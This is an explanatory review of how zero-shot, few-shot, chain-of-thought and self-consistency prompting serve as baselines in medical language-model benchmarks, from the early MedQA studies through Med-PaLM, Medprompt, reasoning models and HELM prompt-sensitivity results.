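# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting as baselines in clinical language-model evaluation, and when structured reasoning helps

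## What are zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting, and what is a baseline for?

Zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting are ways of putting a question to a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model takes a piece of text (the prompt) and extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt does not retrain the model, but two prompts that ask the same medical question can produce different answers, and this can change the model's score on a whole test by many points.

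Clinicians use these techniques to get better answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, suggest zero-shot prompts for discharge summaries, few-shot prompts for diagnostic support and chain-of-thought for complex cases. Researchers also use them as baselines for testing new methods, such as a checklist modelled on physicians' habits or a group of model calls playing different specialists. A baseline is a simpler method, run on the same model and cases, that the new method must beat to count as an improvement.

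### One case, five prompts

Take an invented case:

> A 36-year-old woman has had palpitations, tremor and weight loss for three weeks, since a bad cold. The front of her neck is tender. Her thyroid-stimulating hormone is very low, and a scan shows that her thyroid takes up almost no radioactive iodine. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) Graves' disease (B) toxic multinodular goitre (C) subacute thyroiditis (D) panic disorder

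The answer is C. Here are five ways of posing the case to a model, with made-up outputs.

| Prompt type | What the model receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The case, plus "Give only the letter." | "C" |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought (CoT) | The case, plus "Let's think step by step." | "The low hormone level points to an excess of thyroid hormone. Graves' disease would raise iodine uptake, but uptake is almost nil, so the gland is leaking stored hormone. With a tender neck after a cold, this fits subacute thyroiditis. C" |
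| Few-shot | A handful of other cases, each followed by its correct letter, then the case | "C" |
| Few-shot CoT | The same solved cases, each with a short written explanation before its letter, then the case | An explanation in the style of the examples, then "C" |
| Self-consistency | A CoT prompt, run five times with some randomness in the choice of tokens | Five explanations ending in C, A, C, C and A. The majority answer is C |

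Strictly, "zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked examples, so the first two rows of the table are both zero-shot. Many papers use the term more narrowly. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists "zero-shot" and "zero-shot CoT" as separate baselines, and uses "zero-shot" to mean direct answering, as the term is used in the table.

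The examples in a few-shot prompt are ordinary text placed before the question. They show the model the expected format and level of detail, and sometimes a relevant fact. The study by You and colleagues used five examples. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) chose a new set for each test question, using a similarity measure to find solved questions close to it in meaning.

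Chain-of-thought prompting began as a variant of few-shot prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a written solution between the question and answer in each example. A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" could elicit similar reasoning without examples. They tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model of that year, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The model solved 17.7% of the problems when answering directly and 33.8% when given eight solved examples without explanations. It solved 78.7% with the step-by-step instruction alone and 93.0% with eight examples that included explanations. On these problems, the written steps improved accuracy far more than the examples did. Neither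 team tested medical questions, and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the instruction lowered the same model's score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Self-consistency came from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a paper that appeared at a conference in 2023. The method samples *m* reasoning chains for one question, reads off their final answers *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, and returns the answer *a* that maximises

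Σᵢ 𝟙(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

where the term is 1 if chain *i* ended in *a* and 0 if it did not. This is a plain majority vote, and the explanations play no part in it. The idea behind it is that sound chains tend to converge on one answer while faulty ones scatter. With 40 chains per question, Google's PaLM 540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forty chains also cost about forty times as much to generate as one, and clinical papers usually sample fewer; You and colleagues used three.

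Voting has two problems in medicine. First, a program must be able to count matching answers, which is easy with multiple-choice letters but harder when one chain ends in "subacute thyroiditis" and another in "de Quervain's thyroiditis", two names for the same disease. Second, the chains may share an error. If a model tends to link weight loss and a low thyroid-stimulating hormone level with Graves' disease, most of its chains may end in that diagnosis, and the vote will then select it even when it is wrong.

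### How written reasoning can change an answer

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the text that precedes it. That text includes the prompt and also everything the model has generated so far. In symbols, token *k* comes from the distribution

P(*t*ₖ | prompt, question, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁).

A model that answers directly must get from the case to the letter in one step. With chain-of-thought, the model writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning is part of its input when it chooses a letter. Here the reasoning includes a statement that low iodine uptake rules out an overactive gland, which makes C more probable and A less so. The original procedure of Kojima and colleagues makes this loop easy to see because they ran the model twice. They used the first run to produce the reasoning, then added it after the question, followed by "Therefore, among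 A through E, the answer is", and ran the model again to get the letter.

Wei and colleagues found that, for two large Google models on GSM8K, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting came from the content of the steps and their position before the answer. To test whether the extra tokens helped simply by allowing more computation, they had the model produce a row of dots before its answer, equal in length to the equation needed to solve the problem. In another variant, the model wrote its explanation after the answer, where it could not influence the answer. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary few-shot prompting.

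The same mechanism carries mistakes forward. Suppose the first sentence generated for the thyroid case is "Weight loss and a low thyroid-stimulating hormone in a young woman indicate Graves' disease." Every later token depends on that sentence, and the most likely continuation supports it and explains the scan away. You et al. describe this as a general weakness of standard prompting in diagnosis, in which the reasoning settles on a leading hypothesis early and rarely goes back to the alternatives. When Wei et al. read 50 chains that had led one model to wrong answers in mathematics, 46% were almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or one missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

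Which of these effects is larger depends on the quality of the model. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold no longer holds. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model with about four billion parameters. Adding a step-by-step instruction raised its average over seven medical and general benchmarks from 49.3% to 59.0%.

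A written chain is also weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than it seems. The chain influences the answer but may not fully describe the computation behind it, a question that Wei and colleagues left open.

### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly trained models to reason step by step and at length before answering, whether or not the prompt asks for it. These are called reasoning models. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (Berger, Khanna and colleagues, 2025) takes DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, as the leading example of training by reinforcement learning. In outline, developers have the model attempt many problems and adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers more frequent.

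A reasoning model still reasons when the prompt has no CoT instruction. The user may see only "C", but the model may have generated hundreds of tokens about iodine uptake first. Comparing "direct" and "chain-of-thought" prompts on such a model therefore compares reasoning with reasoning plus a redundant request for it. Aali and colleagues tested both kinds of model on MedCalc-Bench, where the model must compute a clinical value from a patient note. With the CoT prompt, the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), run as a non-reasoning model, rose from 21.0% to 35.3%. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini (January 2025), a reasoning model, went from 34.0% to 34.2%.

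A real no-reasoning condition requires a setting outside the prompt that turns reasoning off, which some models have. Machcha and colleagues ran Qwen models with "thinking mode" on and off, and tested this separately from the CoT instruction. The distinction is becoming more important because reasoning models now lead medical rankings. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, and frontier reasoning models ranked highest.

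### Three kinds of task, and how researchers score them

Most of the evidence on medical prompting comes from multiple-choice exam questions. The score is accuracy, the percentage of questions the model answers correctly, and random guessing among four options yields 25%. To score an answer, a program has to find the chosen letter in the model's response. Warner and colleagues found that some correct answers were marked wrong because of their formatting, especially those from smaller and medically tuned models, so they wrote a grader that accepts the letter, the text of the option or both.

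An early result from Kojima and colleagues shows how much this can distort a comparison. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answering scored 12.7% with one phrase for eliciting the final answer and 54.3% with another. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects answers that the program could not read. Zero-shot CoT scored 54.8% with the first phrase and 52.3% with the second, so the measured effect of step-by-step reasoning was a gain of 42 points or a loss of two, depending on the phrase.

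Four question sets recur throughout this literature, three drawn from examinations and one, PubMedQA, from research abstracts:

- MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled from medical board examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, has 12,723 questions in its English part, some asking for a single fact and others describing a patient.
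- *MedMCQA* (2022) contains about 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, spread over 21 subjects.
- PubMedQA, by Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, poses a research question together with the abstract of a paper, minus its conclusion, and the answer is yes, no or maybe.
- HeadQA, introduced in *HEAD-QA* (2019), collects Spanish examinations for specialist posts in six healthcare fields, and Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, extended it to more than 12,000 questions.

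Machines now score much higher on these sets. The best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. The 61 models in *Medmarks*, many of them small, averaged 78.4%.

In free-text diagnosis, the model reads a case and names the disease without a list of options, and a grader decides whether the answer matches a reference diagnosis. Simple text matching would reject "de Quervain's thyroiditis" if the reference were "subacute thyroiditis", so researchers commonly use a second language model as the grader. You et al. used GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. The score is again a percentage correct, but it now depends on the grader's judgement and the quality of the reference. Warner et al. note that some recent grading models have enough knowledge to correct poor reference answers, which they consider both a benefit and a problem.

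The remaining kind of task is work on patient records: assigning diagnostic codes to a note (classification), pulling out a drug dose or a date (extraction), or condensing a hospital stay into a paragraph (summarising). No single score suits all of these. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, uses exact-match accuracy for tasks with one short or numeric answer. For coding tasks, where a note can carry several labels, it uses an F1 score, which falls when the model assigns wrong codes or misses right ones. For open-ended text, a jury of three language models rates accuracy, completeness and clarity. A five-point gain on one of these scales is therefore not comparable with a five-point gain on another.

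### What a baseline is for

Researchers need a baseline to tell whether a method works, because a model that scores high with the method might have scored as high without it. The size of the reported gain depends on which baseline they choose.

For example, You et al. ran all five of the simple prompts described above. In their own method, several model calls act as medical specialists who alter findings in the case, check how the diagnosis changes, and discuss the results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, this method averaged 39.0% over three sets of free-text diagnoses.

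| Simple prompt, same model | Average accuracy | Lead of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 25.8% | 13.2 points |
| Self-consistency | 27.1% | 11.9 points |
| Direct answering | 27.3% | 11.7 points |
| Few-shot CoT | 34.1% | 4.9 points |
| Few-shot | 35.4% | 3.6 points |

The paper's text highlights the lead of 13.2 percentage points over zero-shot CoT (39.0% against 25.8%, a relative rise of 51%). The lead over the few-shot prompt is only 3.6 points, which is not statistically significant in the paper's test. Adding five solved cases to the prompt therefore recovers 9.6 of the 13.2 points, with no specialists and no discussion. The 13.2-point figure is accurate, but most of it reflects how poorly zero-shot CoT suited this model and these cases.

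The researchers also could not have known beforehand which simple prompt would be strongest. For Llama, it was few-shot prompting without explanations. For Qwen3-8B, a 2025 reasoning model, it was self-consistency, which came within 1.5 points of the new method. For DeepSeek-R1, it was few-shot CoT, which was 4.1 points behind the new method.

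## How did these prompts become the standard comparison in medical testing?

Researchers first tested chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic and everyday knowledge. Medical researchers adopted it within months, and between 2022 and 2024 they tested it, along with few-shot prompting and majority voting, on successive leading models. They mostly used the same question sets, especially MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. Those models are now outdated, but researchers still compare new methods with the prompts from these studies. Some of the best-known gains from this period combine the effect of a prompt with that of something else, such as extra votes or a newer model.

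### The first medical tests

In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Medical Questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) began with InstructGPT (text-davinci-002), the model on which Kojima and colleagues had found large gains in arithmetic, and used the same two-run procedure. They also tried 29 medical variations on "Let's think step by step", such as "Let's derive the differential diagnosis", and included the original and four of the variations in the full comparison.

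The gains in arithmetic did not carry over to medicine. On MedQA, InstructGPT scored 46.0% when answering directly and an average of 46.1% with the five step-by-step wordings. On MedMCQA its score fell from 44.0% to 40.4%, and on PubMedQA from 73.2% to 59.9%. The medical wordings, such as telling the model to think "like a medical expert", did not significantly outperform the original sentence.

Christoffer Hother, a co-author from the clinical immunology department of Copenhagen University Hospital, assessed the written reasoning in 50 of the chains. He marked each one for signs of correct and incorrect reading, knowledge and reasoning, and a chain could receive both kinds of mark. He found evidence that the model had read the question correctly in 90% of the chains, a correctly recalled medical fact in 72%, and at least one sound reasoning step in 70%. However, 62% contained a faulty reasoning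 step, and 58% showed wrong or insufficient knowledge.

Sound reasoning and correct answers also did not always go together. Of the 34 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 59% still included a correct reasoning step, and almost half never narrowed the options down to one. Of the 16 that ended in the right answer, two contained a reasoning error and four a gap in knowledge. One reader assessed all 50 chains, which is a small sample. It may also make the model look worse than it was, since 32% of these chains led to the right answer, against about 46% on the whole test.

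Liévin and colleagues then gained access to Codex (code-davinci-002), a related OpenAI model that accepted longer prompts. They gave it five solved examples with explanations, sampled 100 chains of thought for each question and took the most common answer. By December 2022 this had produced 62.7% on MedMCQA, 78.2% on PubMedQA and 60.2% on MedQA, just above the MedQA pass mark of 60%. The paper presents these as GPT-3.5 results because InstructGPT and Codex both belong to that series.

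These three figures came from few-shot CoT plus a vote that took about 100 times as much computation as a single chain, so they don't measure the effect of step-by-step reasoning alone. With one chain per question, Liévin and colleagues found that CoT was not competitive with direct answering on either model.

The researchers also noticed a bias unrelated to medicine. When InstructGPT answered directly, it chose options C and D too often and A too rarely, and it did much the same after they rearranged the options. They suggested shuffling the options as a possible remedy, and Microsoft researchers built that idea into a prompting method the following year.

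### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

Google researchers released *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) in the same month as the Codex results, and Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) published the final version in *Nature*. The paper is best known for Med-PaLM, a model that the team adapted to give longer answers to patients' questions, but its main multiple-choice results come from Flan-PaLM, the general model that Med-PaLM is based on. Flan-PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and Google had trained it to follow instructions. Clinicians helped choose the worked examples and write the explanations for the CoT prompts.

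The team thought CoT would suit medical questions, since many take several steps to solve. But it only tied with plain few-shot prompting on MedQA and did worse on the other two main question sets. The MedQA score rose, from 60.3% to 67.6%, only when the researchers sampled 11 chains and took a vote, and that became the headline result.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a question has many possible reasoning paths and that a single sampled path may not be the most accurate. This explanation fits the MedQA result well but does not explain PubMedQA, where the vote scored lower than a single chain. They also tried CoT examples from outside medicine and concluded that CoT prompting prepares the model for this type of problem but does not add new knowledge.

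The votes also served as a measure of confidence. The team sampled 41 chains per MedQA question and withheld the answers on which the chains agreed least. When it withheld 45% of the answers, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, followed in May 2023 with Med-PaLM 2. It had a stronger base model, which the team trained further on medical questions, including the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA. They also introduced a more elaborate form of voting called ensemble refinement:

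1. The model writes 11 chains of thought for a question, each with an answer.
2. The researchers paste all 11 into a new prompt, together with the question, and the model writes a refined explanation and answer.
3. They repeat the second step 33 times and take the most common answer.

Ensemble refinement allows a good argument in a few chains to change the outcome, even when a plain vote would reject their answer. Suppose that seven of 11 chains for the thyroid case end in Graves' disease, but the other four include the fact that the gland takes up almost no iodine. A plain vote returns Graves' disease, but a model with all 11 chains in its prompt might use the iodine finding to answer subacute thyroiditis.

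| Model and prompt | Generations per question | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, few-shot | 1 | 60.3% | 56.5% | 79.0% |
| Flan-PaLM, few-shot CoT | 1 | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, self-consistency | 11 | 67.6% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Med-PaLM 2, few-shot | 1 | 79.7% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Med-PaLM 2, self-consistency | 11 | 83.7% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 44 | 85.4% | 72.3% | 75.0% |

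On MedQA, ensemble refinement scored 1.7 points higher than self-consistency, a difference of about 22 of the 1,273 test questions, but used four times as many generations. The published comparison does not include a plain vote over 44 chains, so the gain could come from the refinement step or from more sampling. The table also has no single-chain CoT result for Med-PaLM 2, so the four-point gain from self-consistency combines the effects of reasoning and voting.

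On PubMedQA, by contrast, plain few-shot prompting scored highest for both models. The choice of prompt seems to explain at least part of this. After trying other prompts on separate development questions, Singhal and colleagues raised Med-PaLM 2's score to 79.8% with a single run and 81.8% with a vote over 11 runs.

The way these papers report their scores matters to anyone who uses them as baselines. Flan-PaLM's headline scores use whichever prompt did best on each question set, which was self-consistency for MedQA (67.6%) and plain few-shot prompting for PubMedQA (79.0%). The best result the team reports for Med-PaLM 2, 86.5% on MedQA, comes from a separate version that they fine-tuned on MedQA alone.

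### GPT-4 with the simplest prompts

While Google's researchers were adding stages, a group from Microsoft and OpenAI used a simple prompt. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, would perform for a user with no special knowledge of prompting. To keep the comparison fair, they copied the question template from the Med-PaLM paper, which consists of one introductory sentence, any worked examples, the question and its options. They also raised the probability of the valid answer letters so that the model returned one of them as its only token, which a program could read.

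GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA without examples and 81.4% with five solved questions, drawn at random for each test question. GPT-3.5 scored 50.8% and 53.6% with the same two prompts. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 thus raised the score by about 28 points, while adding examples raised it by less than three. GPT-4 answering with a single letter also scored almost 19 points higher than Codex did with 100 chains of thought.

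The group ran two small side experiments relevant to the choice of baseline. In the first, they tried the two-run "think step by step" procedure on an official sample of the US Medical Licensing Examination and saw no benefit. In the second, they replaced their random examples with ones selected by Google's clinicians and got about the same results. The MedQA score rose from 81.4% to 82.3%, while MedMCQA fell from 72.4% to 71.4%.

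The five-shot score of 81.4% became the usual reference point for GPT-4. Singhal, Tu and colleagues printed it next to 85.4% for Med-PaLM 2, the specialist model, but GPT-4 generated a single token per question while Med-PaLM 2 used 44 generations. When both models had five examples and gave one answer, GPT-4 led 81.4% to 79.7%.

### Medprompt

In November 2023, the Microsoft group tested the elaborate prompting it had earlier left out. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked whether prompting alone, without medical fine-tuning, could lift GPT-4 above Med-PaLM 2. Their method, Medprompt, combines few-shot CoT with self-consistency, and changes how the examples are chosen, who writes the explanations and how the vote works.

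The researchers prepare a library of examples once:

1. An embedding model converts each training question into a vector, a list of numbers. Questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question. If the answer is wrong, the researchers discard the question.

They then do the following for every test question:

3. They convert the test question into a vector and find the five nearest questions in the library.
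4. They put those five into the prompt, each with the reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for it, and add the test question at the end.
5. They shuffle the answer options and have GPT-4 write a chain of thought and an answer. They do this five times, with a new order each time, and take the most common answer.

"Nearest" in step 3 has an exact meaning. For a library question with vector *v* and a test question with vector *w*, the distance is

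*d*(*v*, *w*) = 1 − (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and increases with the angle. For the thyroid case, the five nearest questions would probably include other cases of an overactive or inflamed thyroid.

Shuffling the answer options counters the letter bias that Liévin and colleagues had seen in InstructGPT. Subacute thyroiditis might be option C in one run and option A in the next. Each vote goes to the diagnosis, whatever its letter, so an answer that the model picked only for its position tends to lose. Varying the order also makes the five chains differ more, which helps the vote.

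The filter in step 2 removes reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but it keeps faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Hother had found such reasoning among InstructGPT's correct answers.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, the first result above 90%. It used five generations per question, compared with 44 for Med-PaLM 2. The researchers set aside 20% of every question set until the end to check whether they had overfitted the method to the other questions. Average accuracy was 91.3% on the questions set aside and 90.6% on the others, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the score. The method contains nothing specific to medicine, and it raised zero-shot scores by an average of 7.1 points on the medical sets and 7.3 points on exams in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing.

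Nori and colleagues also ran an ablation, in which they added the parts one after another and measured the change on MedQA.

| Part of Medprompt | Gain on MedQA |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.2 points |
| Reasoning written by GPT-4 | 3.4 points |
| Vote over shuffled options | 2.2 points |

The parts overlap, so adding them in a different order would give different numbers, and the researchers describe their figures as approximations. Increasing the examples to 20 and the votes to 11 added only another 0.4 points.

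In a separate test, the researchers compared GPT-4's explanations with those that clinical experts had written for Med-PaLM 2. Both prompts used five fixed examples and no voting. GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' explanations and 86.9% with its own, which were longer and reasoned in smaller steps. The researchers suggest that the model's own explanations may suit its strengths better, or that the experts' may contain assumptions that do not hold for every question. The extra detail could also have made the difference, and the experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

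This test gives a rough estimate of how much the nearest-neighbour search contributed. Five fixed examples with self-written reasoning gave 86.9%, and the full method gave 90.2%. If the vote accounts for 2.2 points of the 3.3-point difference, choosing similar examples added about one point.

The Medprompt paper reports a total gain of nine points, from 81.4% with five-shot prompting to 90.2%. But the same group later stated that Medprompt had run on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, while the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4 in March. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer model rather than the prompting.

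### When o1-preview overtook Medprompt

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Two months later, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave it the medical questions with a plain zero-shot prompt in *From Medprompt to o1*. It scored 96.0% on MedQA, almost six points more than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from August 2024, scored 84.4% with a zero-shot prompt.

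Medprompt stayed ahead of o1-preview on the clinical-knowledge questions of MMLU, a broad collection of exams, by 95.8% to 93.6%, but o1-preview led on other tests. To check whether o1-preview had seen those questions in training, the researchers built a new test from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after the cut-off date of the model's training data. On its 275 questions, o1-preview scored 98.2% and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt scored 92.7%, so memorised questions cannot account for the whole lead.

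The researchers also varied the prompt for o1-preview, because comparing two models cannot show whether prompting still helps the newer one. Five worked examples significantly lowered its MedQA score over three runs. On the other question sets, examples mostly had no effect or lowered the score. The researchers suspect that several similar cases in the prompt confused the model. A longer task description helped slightly, and a vote across runs with the answer options shuffled improved the score on every set.

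OpenAI advises against giving o1-preview a chain-of-thought instruction, but the prompt could still change how much the model reasoned. One prompt described an emergency and demanded a quick answer, while another told the model to take as much time as it needed. The second produced more reasoning tokens and generally higher accuracy, so even a "zero-shot" score for a reasoning model depends partly on the prompt's wording.

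Accuracy came at a price. In October 2024, o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, including the reasoning that the user never sees, while GPT-4o cost $10. Nori and colleagues worked out what it cost to answer all 1,273 MedQA questions:

| Model and prompt | Approximate accuracy | Approximate cost of the test | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 88% | $5 | 0.4 cents |
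| GPT-4o, Medprompt | 92% | $50 | 4 cents |
| o1-preview, vote over five runs | 96% | $500 | 39 cents |

The two GPT-4o rows isolate the effect of Medprompt better than the original paper did, because both use the same model. Medprompt scored about four points higher than ordinary few-shot prompting and cost ten times as much. A single run of o1-preview was both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, so paying extra to use Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo no longer made sense.

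### Which prompts researchers use now

The studies above tested several prompts on each model, but most research on diagnosis did not. *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work published between January 2019 and July 2024 and found 278 studies that relied on prompting.

| Technique | Studies | Share of the 278 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 194 | 70% |
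| Chain-of-thought | 37 | 13% |
| Few-shot | 35 | 13% |
| Soft prompts (trained vectors in place of words) | 6 | 2% |
| Self-consistency | 4 | 1% |

The counts show which technique each study used, which is not always the baseline it compared against. They add up to almost exactly 278, so the reviewers seem to have assigned each study one main technique, and a study that compared four prompts may be counted only once. Even so, self-consistency was clearly rare in diagnosis research, although it had produced the best MedQA results for both Codex and Flan-PaLM. Zhou and colleagues add that many studies did not compare language models with conventional diagnostic models, which sometimes do better at clinical prediction. Their search ended before the release of o1-preview, so the review cannot show how reasoning models have changed these habits.

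In 2025 and 2026, the choice of prompt has depended largely on the purpose of the test. Benchmarks that rank many models tend to give each one the same plain prompt. MedHELM uses fixed instructions without worked examples. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, the model writes the next reply in a conversation about a health problem, and a grader checks that reply against criteria written by physicians. HealthBench adds no examples or instruction to think step by step. A plain prompt takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it suits some models better than others, which can affect the rankings.

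Evaluations of a single new model often use zero-shot CoT. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2025), for example, used it for written questions and medical images, although OpenAI's GPT-5 can reason without being told to.

Papers that propose a new method now sometimes compare it with the full set of simple prompts, as You and colleagues did in 2026. Machcha and colleagues, also in 2026, picked examples with a similarity search much like Medprompt's. Voting is still the least thorough of the baselines. You and colleagues sampled three reasoning chains per question, compared with 11 for Flan-PaLM and 100 for Codex in 2022.

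## How much can the prompt change a benchmark's scores, and what makes a comparison fair?

Many public rankings test every model with one fixed prompt. Aali and colleagues measured how much the choice of prompt affects the results by testing six models, with five prompts each, on seven benchmarks from Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average accuracy by almost six points. Tuning the prompt automatically added almost nothing to that.

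### Six models, seven benchmarks and five prompts

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, all from early 2025, as well as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3 4B. Four of the seven benchmarks are medical.

| Benchmark | Task | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | Compute a clinical value from a patient note | 1,000 |
| Medec | Decide whether a clinical text contains an error | 597 |
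| HeadQA | Answer questions from Spanish healthcare exams | 1,000 |
| MedBullets | Answer questions in the style of the US licensing exam | 308 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer hard exam questions in many subjects | 1,000 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 446 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | 1,000 |

The five prompts were:

1. The HELM baseline, a short hand-written instruction with no examples and no request for reasoning.
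2. A reformatted direct prompt, which puts the same instruction into a template with labelled fields for input and output. The template comes from DSPy, a programming framework that assembles prompts from separate parts and can tune them.
3. Zero-shot CoT, which adds a "reasoning" field that the model fills in before its answer.
4. BFRS (Bootstrap Few-Shot with Random Search), which keeps the reasoning field and adds a few worked examples.
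5. MIPROv2, which adds worked examples and also rewrites the instruction.

BFRS and MIPROv2 are prompt optimisers, programs that try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that scores best. BFRS first runs the model on training questions and saves those the model answers correctly, together with its reasoning, much as Medprompt does. It then puts random sets of these examples into the prompt, scores each version on separate validation questions and keeps the set with the highest score.

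MIPROv2 collects examples in the same way. It also has a language model propose new instructions, based on a summary of the dataset, some examples and the results of earlier attempts. The program then has to search a large number of combinations of instruction and examples. After each trial it uses the scores so far to estimate two quantities for any candidate combination *v*: how typical *v* is of the high-scoring combinations, ℓ(*v*), and how typical it is of the rest, *g*(*v*). It next tries the candidate with the largest ratio

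ℓ(*v*) / *g*(*v*).

Most trials use a small batch of validation questions to save money, and the program periodically scores the leading candidates on the whole validation set. One instruction it produced for MedCalc-Bench told the model that it was in a busy emergency room and that the patient's life might depend on its accuracy.

Neither optimiser had access to the test questions. The researchers used 90% of the training data for examples and 10% to choose between prompts, then scored the final prompt on the test.

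| Prompt | Average accuracy, six models | Extra prompt tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | 60.5% | 0 |
| Reformatted direct prompt | 61.4% | 138 |
| Zero-shot CoT | 66.2% | 164 |
| Optimised prompts | 66.3% | 1,741 (BFRS), 1,816 (MIPROv2) |

The optimised prompts thus scored only 0.1 points higher than zero-shot CoT, but needed about 11 times as many extra tokens. The most expensive tuning run cost less than $10, so the main cost is the longer prompt sent with every question.

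Gains varied widely between models. Qwen3 4B gained up to 12.6 points over the HELM baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gained about five points with their best prompt, and the reasoning model o3-mini gained 2.3. o3-mini's best average came from the reformatted direct prompt (73.2%, compared with 72.7% for zero-shot CoT), as one would expect from a model that reasons without being prompted to.

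Reformatting made little difference on average, but some individual scores changed substantially. On GPQA, o3-mini rose from 57.6% to 66.6% with the new template, although the prompt contained no examples or request for reasoning. On GSM8K, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3%. Some of these shifts may have other causes, because the researchers reused HELM's published baseline scores where the settings matched instead of rerunning every baseline. Still, scores from two "direct answering" prompts can differ by more than the gains reported for many new methods.

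Zero-shot CoT also differs from the HELM baseline in its template, so the researchers ran a stricter test on MedCalc-Bench. They ran three kinds of prompt (plain, with BFRS examples, and with MIPROv2's examples and instruction), each with and without the reasoning field. With the field, GPT-4o's average score rose from 19.9% to 26.8%, and Qwen3 4B's rose from 8.7% to 21.7%. The other differences between the prompts also mattered less with the field. The standard deviation across Qwen3 4B's prompts fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. This is good evidence that the reasoning produced the gain, at least for these two models on this calculation task.

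The researchers limited outputs to under 200 tokens, which leaves room for only a short chain of thought. The benefit of reasoning might differ with a higher limit.

### When the prompt changes the ranking

Giving each model its best prompt changed the ranking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini on three of the seven benchmarks. The reason is clearest on MedCalc-Bench, where o3-mini led Claude by 34.0% to 21.0% under the fixed prompt. Asking for reasoning raised Claude's score to 35.3%, while o3-mini's best prompt raised its score to only 34.7%. The original 13-point lead therefore came largely from comparing a model that was reasoning with one that was not. The fixed prompt would have misled anyone choosing between the two for clinical calculations, although the remaining 0.6-point difference is too small to put Claude ahead.

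On GSM8K, by contrast, a small difference became a large one. GPT-4o trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 81.1% to 84.0% at baseline but led by 90.7% to 84.2% when each had its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, Claude overtook o3-mini, but the two were within about two points of each other both times, so the change in order could easily be due to chance.

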